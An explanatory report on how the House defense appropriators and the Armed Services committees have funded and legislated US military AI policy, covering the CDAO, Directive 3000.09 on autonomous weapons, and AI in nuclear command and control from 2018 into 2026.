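# House Defense Appropriators, the Armed Services Committees and Military AI Policy

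## How Congress sets and funds military AI policy

The U.S. Congress shapes the military's use of artificial intelligence mainly through two yearly bills from different committees. The House and Senate Armed Services committees (the authorizers) write the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defense policy and recommends funding levels. The House and Senate Appropriations committees (the appropriators) write the bill that provides the money, and their defense subcommittees do most of the drafting. Ken Calvert, a California Republican, chaired the House Appropriations Subcommittee on Defense in 2025 and 2026.

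Three AI issues recur in this work. The first is the authority of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the Department of Defense set up in 2022 as its central office for data and AI. The second is the policy on weapons that can pick and attack targets without an operator. The third is AI in nuclear command and control, which consists of the people, procedures and systems that detect a nuclear attack and carry the President's orders. The authorizers' views on these issues are fairly easy to find because writing policy is their job. The appropriators' views are harder to find, but little can be concluded from that without knowing what an appropriations bill can and can't do.

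### Two tracks from one budget request

Authorization and appropriations both start with the President's budget request, which is due in early February and often late. In 2025 the House Committee on Appropriations went ahead with its $832 billion defense bill without a complete request. In its report on the bill, *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2026* (2025), the committee complained that it could not examine current program data against a full request.

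On the policy track, each Armed Services committee holds hearings on the request and then drafts its own bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021). Members amend the draft and vote on it in a markup. Each committee typically also issues a report that gives its reasons and adds guidance for the department (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The bill then goes to the floor of its chamber, where members can amend it again before voting. The House and Senate versions always differ, so senior members negotiate a single text, either in a formal conference or informally. Both chambers vote on that text and the President signs it, usually in December. Congress had enacted an NDAA for 64 fiscal years in a row by fiscal year 2025, and that year's act ran to 794 pages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on navigating the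 bill.

Appropriations bills follow the same steps, plus one at the start. The full Appropriations Committee divides a total among its twelve subcommittees, so the defense subcommittee does not set its spending limit alone. It also faces a firmer deadline, because the fiscal year begins on October 1. If no new act has passed by then, Congress normally passes a continuing resolution, which temporarily extends earlier funding levels and usually bars the department from starting new programs. This can delay an AI program that the NDAA has just created by months, even if no one opposes it.

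In principle, Congress sets defense policy before it provides the money, but in practice the two processes overlap. The House appropriators filed their fiscal 2026 report on June 16, 2025, about six months before that year's NDAA became law. They could respond to the authorizers' drafts or to the previous year's act, but not to the final text.

### What each law can do alone

The NDAA can create an office, set conditions on a weapon, order a study or authorize a funding amount, but it does not provide budget authority, the legal power to commit government money. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the NDAA process says the act has historically been a fairly reliable sign of what Congress will later fund.

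In a hypothetical case, the NDAA authorizes $100 million for a program to test target-recognition software and requires a safety report before any unit uses the software. The defense appropriations act provides $60 million. The department can spend only that amount, because the other $40 million was a recommendation that the appropriators did not follow. The safety report is still due, because that requirement does not depend on the amount of funding.

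If the NDAA never mentions the program but the appropriations act still provides $60 million, the department could generally run it under its existing powers, with no safety report. If the NDAA requires the report but the appropriators provide no money, the requirement stays in law with no program to apply it to.

The appropriators may have left the $40 million gap because they disliked the software, thought the program could not use $100 million in one year, or needed the money for a ship. Their funding tables often give a brief reason, such as "early to need" or "unjustified growth", which is better evidence of intent than the size of the cut.

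### The appropriators' tools

Setting the total is only one of the ways in which appropriators can steer a program:

- The amount in a budget line. Research and procurement money runs through numbered lines, and the committee's tables show what it added to or took from each.
- Funding limitations, which forbid or delay spending for a stated purpose. They typically open with the words "none of the funds". Authorizers use them too.
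- General provisions, which apply across many accounts. They fill Title VIII of the House's fiscal 2026 bill. Most lapse with the fiscal year unless the text makes them permanent, while an NDAA provision can stay in force for decades.
- Report language, meaning instructions in the report that accompanies the bill. It isn't law, but officials usually follow it, partly because the same subcommittee will write next year's bill.
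- Control over moving money between programs, known as reprogramming when the money stays within one account. Above certain thresholds the department asks the defense committees, authorizers included, for approval first.

The yearly defense appropriations act lets the Defense Department transfer some money between accounts, but only for unforeseen, higher-priority needs, and never for an item that Congress has denied. If the appropriators cut an AI project from the budget, officials can't use that authority to restore it later.

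### The House rule against legislating in spending bills

Clause 2 of House Rule XXI bars a regular appropriations bill from funding purposes that no law has authorized and from changing existing law. The House enforces the rule only when a member raises a point of order. If the chair agrees, the offending provision comes out of the bill.

A funding limitation, such as a clause that denies funds to a named AI system for the coming year, is normally in order because it only withholds money. But a clause that orders the Secretary of Defense to certify the system's safety gives an official a new duty. That counts as legislating, so any member could object to it. Much of what people mean by AI policy (definitions, review procedures, the powers of an office) resembles the certification clause.

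The House can waive Rule XXI and regularly does so for appropriations bills. Before a major bill reaches the floor, the Rules Committee proposes terms for the debate, which commonly protect the appropriators' text from objections under the rule. The defense appropriations bill usually needs this protection because Congress has not yet passed the NDAA that would authorize much of its spending. But the Rules Committee can leave a provision unprotected, and an Armed Services chair who sees appropriators writing defense policy has a reason to ask it to do so.

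Rule XXI therefore explains, at best, only part of why a spending bill contains little on AI. House appropriators do write provisions that affect existing law. The House Committee on Appropriations' fiscal 2026 report lists, over about eleven pages, the provisions that change how existing law applies, a category that includes many funding limitations. The rule also does not cover report language, so a subcommittee could comment on autonomous weapons in its report without a waiver. Omitting the subject from the report is thus slightly more informative than omitting it from the bill, but it is still far from evidence of opposition. The members may have been satisfied with the authorizers' text or busy with something else.

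### Who pays for nuclear systems

Congress spreads nuclear funding across several bills. The Energy and Water Development bill gives the Department of Energy money for nuclear warheads. A different subcommittee writes the defense appropriations bill, which does not fund warheads or military construction, according to the House Committee on Appropriations' fiscal 2026 report.

Nuclear command and control systems are funded mostly through the defense bill. The same House report has sections on the Next Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared satellites, which watch for missile launches, and on strategic satellite communications, which connect the President and commanders with nuclear forces. Both are listed under Space Force research. The military construction bill funds bases and buildings for such systems.

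The NDAA covers the Energy Department's nuclear weapons programs as well as the Pentagon's, so the Armed Services Committees can write one rule for both. The House defense appropriators can't attach conditions to warhead money, but they can attach them to funding for the satellites, aircraft and software that carry a launch order. That gives them jurisdiction to address AI in nuclear command and control if they choose to.

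### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense, rather than Congress, set the main American policy on autonomous weapons. It issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator, even if a person is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous system is intended to engage only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A missile sent against a particular formation of enemy tanks would therefore be semi-autonomous, but one sent to search an area for any tank of a certain model would be autonomous, because a model does not count as a specific group.

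The directive covers both kinds of weapon from design through use, whether the force is lethal or not. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand. It also excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons, which may be the exclusion that matters most for current AI. Software that drafts a target list for a human planner, for example, appears to fall outside the directive. The House Armed Services Committee's 2026 bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole software-driven sequence from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system itself.

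The directive's central standard is that weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the department for carrying this ambiguity over from the 2012 version. As Horowitz (2025) argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the text does not require a human to approve each strike, although people often take the phrase to mean that. Reviewers look for human judgment in the planning and employment of a weapon, so a commander may exercise it hours before the weapon picks its target.

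The more concrete requirements concern performance. Developers must test the weapon under realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts. The weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or break off or ask an operator for further input. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls and switch its functions on and off.

Autonomous weapons outside the exempt categories also need two senior reviews. Before formal development, the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. They check that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that test plans exist, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. Before fielding, the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Acquisition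 and Sustainment and the Vice Chairman must approve. At this stage they want test results, trained operators, a complete legal review, and proof that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behavior. If the algorithms, mission, environment or targets later change substantially from what the officials approved, the weapon must go through the reviews again.

Formal development of a major program begins at Milestone B, when the department commits to engineering a product. Congress can fund years of earlier research on an autonomous weapon before any of these officials has to approve it.

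Four kinds of weapon need no senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with personnel, or craft with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only materiel (equipment, as opposed to people);
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again selecting only materiel;
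- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel.

An autonomous weapon meant to select people as targets fits none of these. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need if one of the reviewing officials requests it. The waiver does not cover the human-judgment standard or the military departments' separate duty to conduct legal reviews.

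Outsiders cannot easily judge how strictly officials apply these rules. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the review process.

The 2023 revision changed the policy less than its added length suggests. Breaking Defense reported that the policy grew from 15 pages to 24, with added ethical principles for AI, a flowchart for deciding which weapons need review, and a working group to support the reviewers. The revision gave the CDAO, which did not exist in 2012, a seat in that group and the job of issuing guidance on testing AI in weapons. The exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed craft was also new. An official quoted by the Department of Defense described the update as "a clarification, not a major change". Experts who spoke to Breaking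 Defense also saw no major new limits, and some welcomed the clearer path to approval, but Human Rights Watch considered the revision a missed opportunity.

Congress did not vote on the 2012 or 2023 version of the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons. Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, approved the 2023 version, which cancelled the earlier one. Her successors can replace it in the same way unless Congress puts its contents into law. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed putting the review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

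By then a rewrite was under way. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, gave the Secretary 90 days, until September 3, to issue an updated directive, and ordered a review every year after that. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite and asked what safeguards would accompany any change that sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgment. The update was still pending on July 24, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the definitions while keeping their basic structure.

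Because of the yearly review, a law that only tells the department to follow Directive 3000.09 could let it decide each year what it has to follow. If the law instead spelled out the two reviews and the human-judgment standard, those requirements would hold until Congress changed them.

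## 2018 to 2024: the first AI laws and the Pentagon's AI office

Between 2018 and 2024 Congress wrote a good deal of law about who in the Pentagon should run AI but very little about what AI may do in a weapon. The Armed Services Committees left Directive 3000.09 to the department and required only notices and reports about it. On AI and nuclear weapons, they adopted only a statement of policy, after a bill with an outright ban had failed to pass. The House defense appropriators funded the new AI office, but in their fiscal 2024 report they also treated AI as a reason to spend less on civilian staff.

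### From a coordinator to an office

The first of these laws was the NDAA for fiscal 2019, which President Trump signed on August 13, 2018. Section 238 gave the Secretary of Defense one year to name a senior official to coordinate work on AI and machine learning, as Inside Global Tech's *AI Update NDAA Renewal Addresses Uses and Implications of AI* (2018) explains. The Secretary also had to produce a strategic plan, according to CNAS's *New defense policy a reminder that US is not alone* (2018). A separate provision set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body. The American Institute of Physics credits that provision mainly to Elise Stefanik, who then chaired the House Armed Services subcommittee on emerging threats.

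Section 238 also defined AI broadly. Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* reproduces the definition, which is a list of alternatives. One covers systems that solve tasks requiring human-like perception, planning or physical action, and another covers any set of techniques, including machine learning, "designed to approximate a cognitive task". A logistics program and an armed drone could both qualify, so the coordinator's remit was very wide from the start.

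The House authorizers at first also proposed an AI policy and oversight council, which the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering would have established under a draft section of the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 5515* (2018). The enacted section relied on the designated official instead, and the council idea came back five years later in a different form.

The department was already organizing itself. In June 2018, two months before the act became law, it had created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) to help the military services adopt AI. Congress had defined a job, and the department had chosen the body to do it. The NDAAs of the next few years mostly adjusted that arrangement:

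- **Fiscal 2020.** Section 256 required a strategy for educating service members in AI, and section 260 required twice-yearly reports on the JAIC.
- **Fiscal 2021.** Section 232 placed the JAIC under the Deputy Secretary of Defense. It had previously answered to the department's Chief Information Officer, a lower-ranking post. Section 808 gave the JAIC's director authority to buy things directly, with a cap of $75 million a year in new contracts through fiscal 2025.
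- **Fiscal 2022.** Section 226 ordered a review of possible AI applications and measures of how well the department was adopting them.
- **Fiscal 2023.** Section 1513 called for priority projects in data management and AI.

The cap in section 808 was tight, at about an eighth of the $615 million that the department later requested for its AI office's main research line in fiscal 2024. A new organization with little contracting experience could make purchases without going through another agency, but it could not become a major buyer.

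Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered the CDAO's formation in a December 2021 memorandum. No NDAA created the office. It opened in February 2022 and reached full operation that June. It absorbed the JAIC, the Chief Data Officer's staff and the Defense Digital Service, a small team of software engineers. Its first head, Craig Martell, reported to the Deputy Secretary, as the JAIC's director had.

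### What the fiscal 2024 act added

The act for fiscal 2024 gave the CDAO its most important statutory powers. Under section 1521, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Section 1521*, the officer "may access and control", on the Secretary's behalf, any data that a component of the department collects, acquires or uses. A central AI office usually has trouble getting data because each service holds its own maintenance records, sensor feeds and personnel files. Before the act, a service that did not want to share could argue that the CDAO had no right to ask. Section 1523 requires the Secretary and the CDAO to provide infrastructure for managing data, according to GovWin IQ's *Data and Analytics Provisions in the FY 2024 NDAA*.

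Section 1521 also revived the council by amending section 238 of the 2018 law to establish a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Governing Council. The CDAO heads the council, which must meet at least twice a year. Its members include the under secretaries for policy, acquisition, research and intelligence, the Chief Information Officer, and the acquisition chiefs of the military departments. Its duties include simplifying the department's AI organization and issuing guidance on ethics and on unintended bias in algorithms. The council can also review AI program funding to check that each investment complies with department policy, but only as far as the CDAO considers necessary.

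That review could embarrass a program. It doesn't amount to a veto, since the section gives the council no power to stop a purchase or to approve a weapon. Nor does the section fix the office's place in the Pentagon hierarchy. Some of the CDAO's powers therefore rest on law and others on decisions that the department's leaders can reverse:

| Power or duty | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Coordinating AI work across the department | Statute (fiscal 2019, section 238), though the Secretary picks the official |
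| Buying directly, up to $75 million a year | Statute (fiscal 2021, section 808), written for the JAIC's director |
| Access to and control of components' data | Statute (fiscal 2024, section 1521) |
| Heading the Governing Council | Statute (fiscal 2024, section 1521) |
| The merger of several offices into one, and its staff | Department decision, 2021 to 2022 |
| A seat in the autonomous weapons working group, and guidance on testing AI | Directive 3000.09 |

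Congress named the officer in statute, which made the post hard to abolish without a new law. But a Secretary could still weaken the CDAO by cutting its staff. And because the officer holds power over data "on behalf of" the Secretary, the Secretary could also side with the services whenever they resisted a request for data.

At a House hearing with Martell and the Chief Information Officer, John Sherman, the member who opened the session complained that AI and software policies Congress had passed a year earlier seemed "to have made little progress," according to the hearing transcript. This was one member's impression, and opening statements at oversight hearings are often harsh. But it fits the pattern of the laws, which kept adding coordination duties to an organization that had trouble getting other offices to cooperate.

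### Notices about autonomous weapons

Congress took a much lighter approach to Directive 3000.09. Section 251 of the fiscal 2024 act requires the Secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive and explain the change. The authorizers added this requirement in December 2023, eleven months after the department revised the directive on its own.

The 30-day period starts when the policy changes, so the committees learn of a new policy after it has taken effect. Section 251 does not let them block it, but it gives them a prompt, official account, early enough to call a hearing or add a provision to the next NDAA.

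Section 1066 of the fiscal 2025 act requires yearly reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems. Pentagon officials had been refusing to tell reporters which weapons had gone through review, and the reports give the committees a way to find out. The public may learn little if the details are classified.

The phrase "congressional defense committees" covers the Appropriations committees as well as Armed Services, so the House defense appropriators can use information that the authorizers demanded. If a yearly report showed that the department was fielding a weapon before its tests were complete, the appropriators could cut that weapon's budget line without writing any policy of their own.

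### A nuclear launch ban and a policy statement

In April 2023 Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck, the only Republican of the four, introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a public statement of nuclear strategy, had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to the President's decisions on using nuclear weapons. The sponsors wanted a law because a later administration could drop the promise in its own review.

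Their bill would have barred the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a nuclear launch, with an autonomous weapon that lacked meaningful human control. A funding ban is a strong form of prohibition because officials who spend money that Congress has forbidden them to spend can violate the Antideficiency Act, which carries administrative and criminal penalties. The ban was also narrow. It probably would not have covered an AI system whose analysis of satellite data led to a false warning to the President of incoming missiles, because the system would not itself have launched anything. Many specialists worry more about that kind of error than about a machine with launch authority, which no American official has publicly proposed.

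Neither chamber passed the bill. The authorizers addressed other aspects of nuclear command and control in the fiscal 2024 NDAA. According to Defense One (2023), that act created a team to defend the networks against cyberattack and established a new major force program, a budget category that groups related spending from across the department so Congress can see it in one place.

A year later, Congress addressed AI in section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 act, which sets out a US policy that the use of AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards. The section mentions the functioning of weapons, the validation of communications from command authorities, and the principle that carrying out a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action.

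The statement in section 1638 covers more than the 2023 bill, because it applies to communications as well as launch, but it has much less legal force. It withholds no money and requires no official to certify anything. If the Air Force bought software that checked launch messages automatically, the department could say that the safeguards remained intact, and section 1638 provides no procedure for testing that claim. Under the 2023 bill, a lawyer or auditor would have had to determine, as a question of fact, whether a human controlled each covered system. The word "meaningful" in that bill also leaves room for argument, but an official who got the answer wrong would have been spending money illegally.

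Officials can still cite a policy statement in internal disputes, and a later Congress can turn its wording into a requirement. The statement may also have been the most the negotiators could agree on. National Law Review's *Key Provisions on Artificial Intelligence in Fiscal Year 2025 NDAA* (2025) reports that the Armed Services committees released the compromise text on December 7, 2024, without many of the AI bills that members had hoped to attach.

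### More money for the AI office

For fiscal 2024, the House defense appropriators proposed more money for the CDAO than the department had requested. A draft funding table from the House Appropriations Committee (2023) raises the office's main research line from $615.2 million to $704.6 million. Roughly $60 million of the increase was new money. The committee moved the remaining $29 million from thirteen other budget lines, including operational testing and a system for reporting readiness, to bring scattered digital projects under one office.

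The table cuts a smaller CDAO line from $17.2 million to $13.4 million for "excess growth" and leaves the office's intelligence line at $34.4 million. Together, the three lines rise 13 percent, from about $667 million to $752 million. The new total is very close to the $751 million that Ken Calvert cited on the House floor, according to the Congressional Record's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2024* (2023).

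Both House committees strengthened the CDAO. The authorizers gave it control of other offices' data, and the appropriators gave it some of those offices' money. The appropriators filed their report in June 2023, before section 1521 became law in December. Their figures were only the House's. The final allocations came in March 2024, in an explanatory statement that the appropriations act treats as equivalent to a conference report's (Congressional Record, 2024).

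The House Appropriations Committee's report *Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2024* (2023) praises the creation of the CDAO but warns that "unclear roles and responsibilities" could undermine it. It gives the officer 120 days after enactment to explain who does what, in coordination with six other offices. Some of those offices sit on the Governing Council, but the Comptroller, the chief operational tester and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the military, do not.

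The appropriators also raised different subjects from the authorizers. They asked about command-and-control networks, business practices, how quickly money reaches programs, and checks for foreign influence in companies and universities that receive department funding. They did not ask in that passage about ethics or bias, which the authorizers included in the council's duties. The appropriators also wanted the CDAO to build a secure website where Congress could follow DIU projects and officials could approve decisions quickly. They set aside $50 million of the new money for this and related work, and required a progress report within a year. They shared the authorizers' worry about coordination but saw the office largely as a provider of management tools.

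### AI as a reason to cut civilian staff

The appropriators acted most independently in the civilian workforce section of the same report. Civilian pay had grown by about $15 billion between fiscal 2018 and 2022, to more than $101 billion. The committee called this growth unsustainable, "particularly with the maturation of commercial technologies" such as AI and robotic process automation, software that does repetitive clerical tasks. It recommended cutting $1.095 billion and exempted workers in shipyards, repair depots, health care and sexual assault response.

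The cut was about 1 percent of the civilian payroll. Calvert told the House that nobody would be fired, because some parts of the department were losing up to 14 percent of their employees a year anyway and could leave those posts empty. In the same part of his speech, he presented the money for the CDAO as a way to speed up business modernization.

Betty McCollum, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, opposed the cut. She said that ten years earlier Congress had ordered the department to cut $10 billion in civilian personnel over five years, and that this had saved nothing substantial because the work moved to contractors who cost more. Her objection applies even if AI can do clerical work, because an office that loses staff before the software arrives still has invoices to process.

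The committee's timetable strengthens that objection. In its report, the committee gave the Secretary 120 days after the bill became law to produce a plan for adopting AI and automation, with goals, a schedule and a forecast of staff savings. The billion-dollar reduction would take effect with the bill, so the appropriators had put a figure on the savings before the department had estimated them. They based the amount on a general judgment about what private companies were doing. To press for the plan, they barred spending on a planned civilian workforce incentive fund until 30 days after the plan arrived.

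Section 1521 of the NDAA contains no equivalent provision. It sets no savings target, and the only workforce duty it gives the council is to teach personnel about data and AI. The initiative came from the appropriators, whose purpose differed from the authorizers', but the two measures could operate side by side without legal conflict.

### Drones and warning satellites

In its fiscal 2024 report, the committee supported the full $392 million request for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside fighters, but worried that refining the concept too much would delay the use of existing technology. It asked the Air Force how the available autonomy fitted its plans for the aircraft, or how it would make up for "the lack thereof". It also recommended just over $1 billion for the DIU to start fielding large numbers of cheap drones, munitions and other systems within one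 to three years. The committee criticized the department for giving too little priority to arming drones and using them in swarms.

In these passages the appropriators wanted speed. They did not mention the senior reviews under Directive 3000.09, and no heading in the report's table of contents refers to the directive. The notice that section 251 requires costs almost nothing, so it gave a spending committee little to act on. But the DIU funding did not exempt any drone from senior review, even if it helped a weapon reach that review sooner.

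Under a separate heading on nuclear command and control, the committee objected to a Space Force plan to cancel the third of its new high-orbit missile-warning satellites and rely on larger numbers of satellites in other orbits. The committee found no analysis showing that the replacements could serve the nuclear mission. It ordered the head of US Strategic Command to assess the effects and told the Space Force to hold back 10 percent of the year's money for a related satellite program until the assessment arrived.

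In the summer of 2023, the appropriators showed that they were willing to use money to get answers about nuclear command. Their concern then was a missing satellite, but the method would work equally well for AI. They could have withheld part of a warning program's budget until Strategic Command explained how its software reached conclusions about an attack.

### The other three years

Fiscal 2024 is the only year for which the figures and instructions allow a comparison this close. McCollum chaired the subcommittee for the fiscal 2022 and 2023 bills, when Democrats held the House. A House bill can differ substantially from the final law. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2023* lists $752.4 billion for the House's fiscal 2023 bill, H.R. 8236, and $788.5 billion for the version Congress enacted in December 2022 as part of a larger spending package.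 These totals do not show whether the subcommittee agreed with the authorizers on AI.

The House Appropriations Committee filed *Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2025* (2024) on June 17, 2024, almost six months before the authorizers released their final wording on lethal autonomous weapons and nuclear safeguards. Calvert told the House that his bill provided $833 billion, 1 percent more than the year before, in line with a government-wide spending deal (Congressional Record, 2024). The bill never became law, and Congress instead funded the department for fiscal 2025 through a full-year continuing resolution, so the new reporting duties took effect without a new defense spending bill.

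## 2025 to early 2026: a long AI policy law and a spending report with little on AI

The fiscal 2026 NDAA, which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025, contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI. In their report for the same fiscal year, filed six months earlier, the House defense appropriators discussed AI mostly as a feature of factories, business software and night-vision equipment. Their instructions on operations, procurement and research never mention the CDAO or Directive 3000.09.

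Timing explains a good part of the apparent split between the committees. The appropriators wrote their report without a full budget request, before the Pentagon moved the CDAO and before the authorizers had settled their bill. They recommended money for one AI project, a network of automated factories, months before the NDAA that authorized it became law.

### A year without a defense spending act

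In March 2025, more than five months into the fiscal year, Congress abandoned regular fiscal 2025 spending bills and passed a full-year continuing resolution. Section 1422 directed the Defense Department to consult the appropriators while preparing its own plan for spending the money. The appropriators gave the department line-by-line figures during those consultations, according to the House Committee on Appropriations, but the department later changed some of them.

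One large change was to Sentinel, the new land-based nuclear missile. The appropriators had provided $3.2 billion for it, and the Air Force's plan cut that by almost $1.2 billion. The committee complained that such a large change should have come with a detailed explanation. AI programs had no more protection from such changes in fiscal 2025 than Sentinel did. Regular defense bills leave less room for them. Section 8006 of the House's fiscal 2026 bill, as summarized by the House Appropriations Committee (2025), gives the funding tables the same force as the text of the act.

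The appropriators still succeeded in moving the uncrewed Collaborative Combat Aircraft out of the budget line for the Air Force's next fighter. While the two programs shared a line, Congress had trouble tracking how much the Air Force spent on each.

The CDAO's main development line was already shrinking before Congress acted. The department requested $371.8 million for it in fiscal 2025, down from $615.2 million a year earlier, according to HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO)*. Some of the drop may reflect money that moved to other lines.

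The continuing resolution also weakened the appropriators' instructions. Normally, House and Senate negotiators issue a joint explanatory statement that endorses most of the report language from both chambers. The resolution had no such statement, so the Senate never agreed to the instructions in the House committee's June 2024 report. The authorizers avoided this problem because their fiscal 2025 NDAA was already law.

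### The House report of June 2025

The House appropriators wrote their fiscal 2026 bill from an "abbreviated budget proposal" because they wanted Congress to finish on time, but the missing detail "hampered" their search for savings.

The lack of a request makes the report harder to interpret. In the operating tables, the House Appropriations Committee (2025) compared its figures with fiscal 2025 spending instead of the department's request, so a reader can see whether a line grew or shrank but not whether the committee overruled the department. The line-by-line research request, the Department of Defense's *Exhibit R-1 FY 2026 President's Budget* (2025), is dated June 2025, the month the committee filed its report.

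The largest AI item in the written part of the report is about manufacturing. The committee wanted the department to adopt "AI-driven additive manufacturing factories", which could use the same tools to print metal parts for ships, missiles or aircraft, and could make commercial goods in peacetime. It recommended more than $131.7 million to start a Civil Reserve Manufacturing Network of these factories, and gave the department 30 days after enactment to present a plan for qualifying the first one.

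The other AI passages are smaller:

- The committee urged the Navy to explore commercial supply-chain software that uses AI, and required a report on the systems its program managers already had.
- It asked for quarterly updates on technology work with Britain and Australia under the AUKUS security partnership, with AI and autonomy as one of several fields.
- It encouraged the Army to review AI for night-vision and similar equipment, so that soldiers would not have to adjust the image by hand. This is the only AI item with its own heading, and it carries no deadline.
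- It worried that progress in AI had increased competition for technical staff who could hold security clearances.

The last of these is a change of emphasis from 2023, when the same committee cited AI as a reason to employ fewer civilians. The operating tables also add $15 million for "AI/ML for national security" in an Air Force cybersecurity line and $10 million for an "autonomous pilot" at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East. Neither entry has a description, so the tables show that members wanted the work done but do not indicate any rules for it.

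The committee did not mention AI in its section on the DIU. It praised the unit's help in buying commercial software and warned against depending on a single vendor. It also asked that the DIU keep "uninhibited access to Department leadership" during a Pentagon review of innovation offices. The committee made no similar request for the CDAO, which was about to lose some of its access.

### Testing and nuclear communications

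The appropriators came closest to the concerns behind Directive 3000.09 in a passage on weapons testing. The committee objected that the Pentagon was reorganizing its chief operational tester's office and cutting the office's staff while planning to field new systems at an unprecedented rate. It gave the Secretary 30 days after enactment to list the tests that would stop and explain how the department would meet the demand for independent testing. It also stated that computer models would not replace live tests.

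The directive requires realistic testing before an autonomous weapon goes into service, so a smaller test office could affect that review. The committee did not make this connection. Its argument applied equally to trucks and radios, so the passage can hardly be counted as a position on autonomous weapons. But the committee did use report language to defend the test office, on which the authorizers' policy partly depends.

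In 2025 the committee recommended $494.9 million for Collaborative Combat Aircraft and asked for quarterly briefings on schedule and funding. It did not repeat its 2023 question about whether the available autonomy was good enough for these aircraft.

The committee was much more cautious about speed in nuclear command and control. The Space Force was considering a fast-track purchasing method for the Evolved Strategic Satellite Communications program, which will carry leaders' orders to nuclear forces. The committee wrote that the method suited quick prototypes but not a system of this cost and importance. It recommended $1.13 billion for the program and ordered a review of the purchasing strategy. It also told the Air Force to reconsider plans to curtail a set of missile-warning satellites, because the replacements were not designed to meet nuclear command needs.

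Both systems will presumably rely heavily on software, but the committee did not ask what part AI would play. The same bill would forbid spending on nuclear-armed missile interceptors and on cutting the number of strategic delivery vehicles and launchers. A clause on AI in launch communications could have been written as a similar spending ban. The report does not explain why the bill lacks such a clause, and nothing in the report opposes the nuclear policy statement that Congress had adopted six months earlier.

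### The CDAO moves down a level

In August 2025 the department transferred oversight of the CDAO from the Deputy Secretary to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Some analysts feared that the change could signal less attention to AI and "create new bureaucratic barriers" to fielding it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. But an under secretary who specializes in technology may have more time for the office than the Deputy Secretary, who runs the whole department from day to day.

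The move reversed the authorizers' decision in the fiscal 2021 NDAA to place the CDAO's predecessor under the Deputy Secretary. It also put the head of the governing council that the fiscal 2024 act created in the awkward position of reporting to one of the council's members. The CDAO kept the legal right to other offices' data, but an officer who reports to an under secretary rather than the Deputy Secretary is in a weaker position to press a reluctant military service for its records.

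The office also planned to eliminate its chief technology officer position and that officer's directorate in the fiscal 2026 budget, MeriTalk reported. An official attributed this to the department's wider efficiency drive. In the same budget, the department requested nothing for the CDAO's smaller research line, which had received $9.3 million in fiscal 2025, according to HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities*. That line was always a small part of the office's funding, so we can infer little about the total budget from its elimination in the request.

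The House appropriators filed their report in June, before the move, and Calvert opened the floor debate on the bill on July 16 (Congressional Record, 2025). That the report does not mention the CDAO's new place in the hierarchy is therefore no evidence that they approved of it. The authorizers had more time to respond, since they did not finish the NDAA until December.

### The NDAA of December 2025

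The House approved the negotiated text of the NDAA by 312 to 112 on December 10, and the Senate approved it by 77 to 20 a week later, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The act is 1,259 pages long (Kraus 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*). AI has its own subtitle in the part on cyberspace, and other AI provisions appear throughout the act. Many of the AI provisions are meant to speed up adoption, while others require standards and policies for how the Defense Department uses AI, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold 2026).

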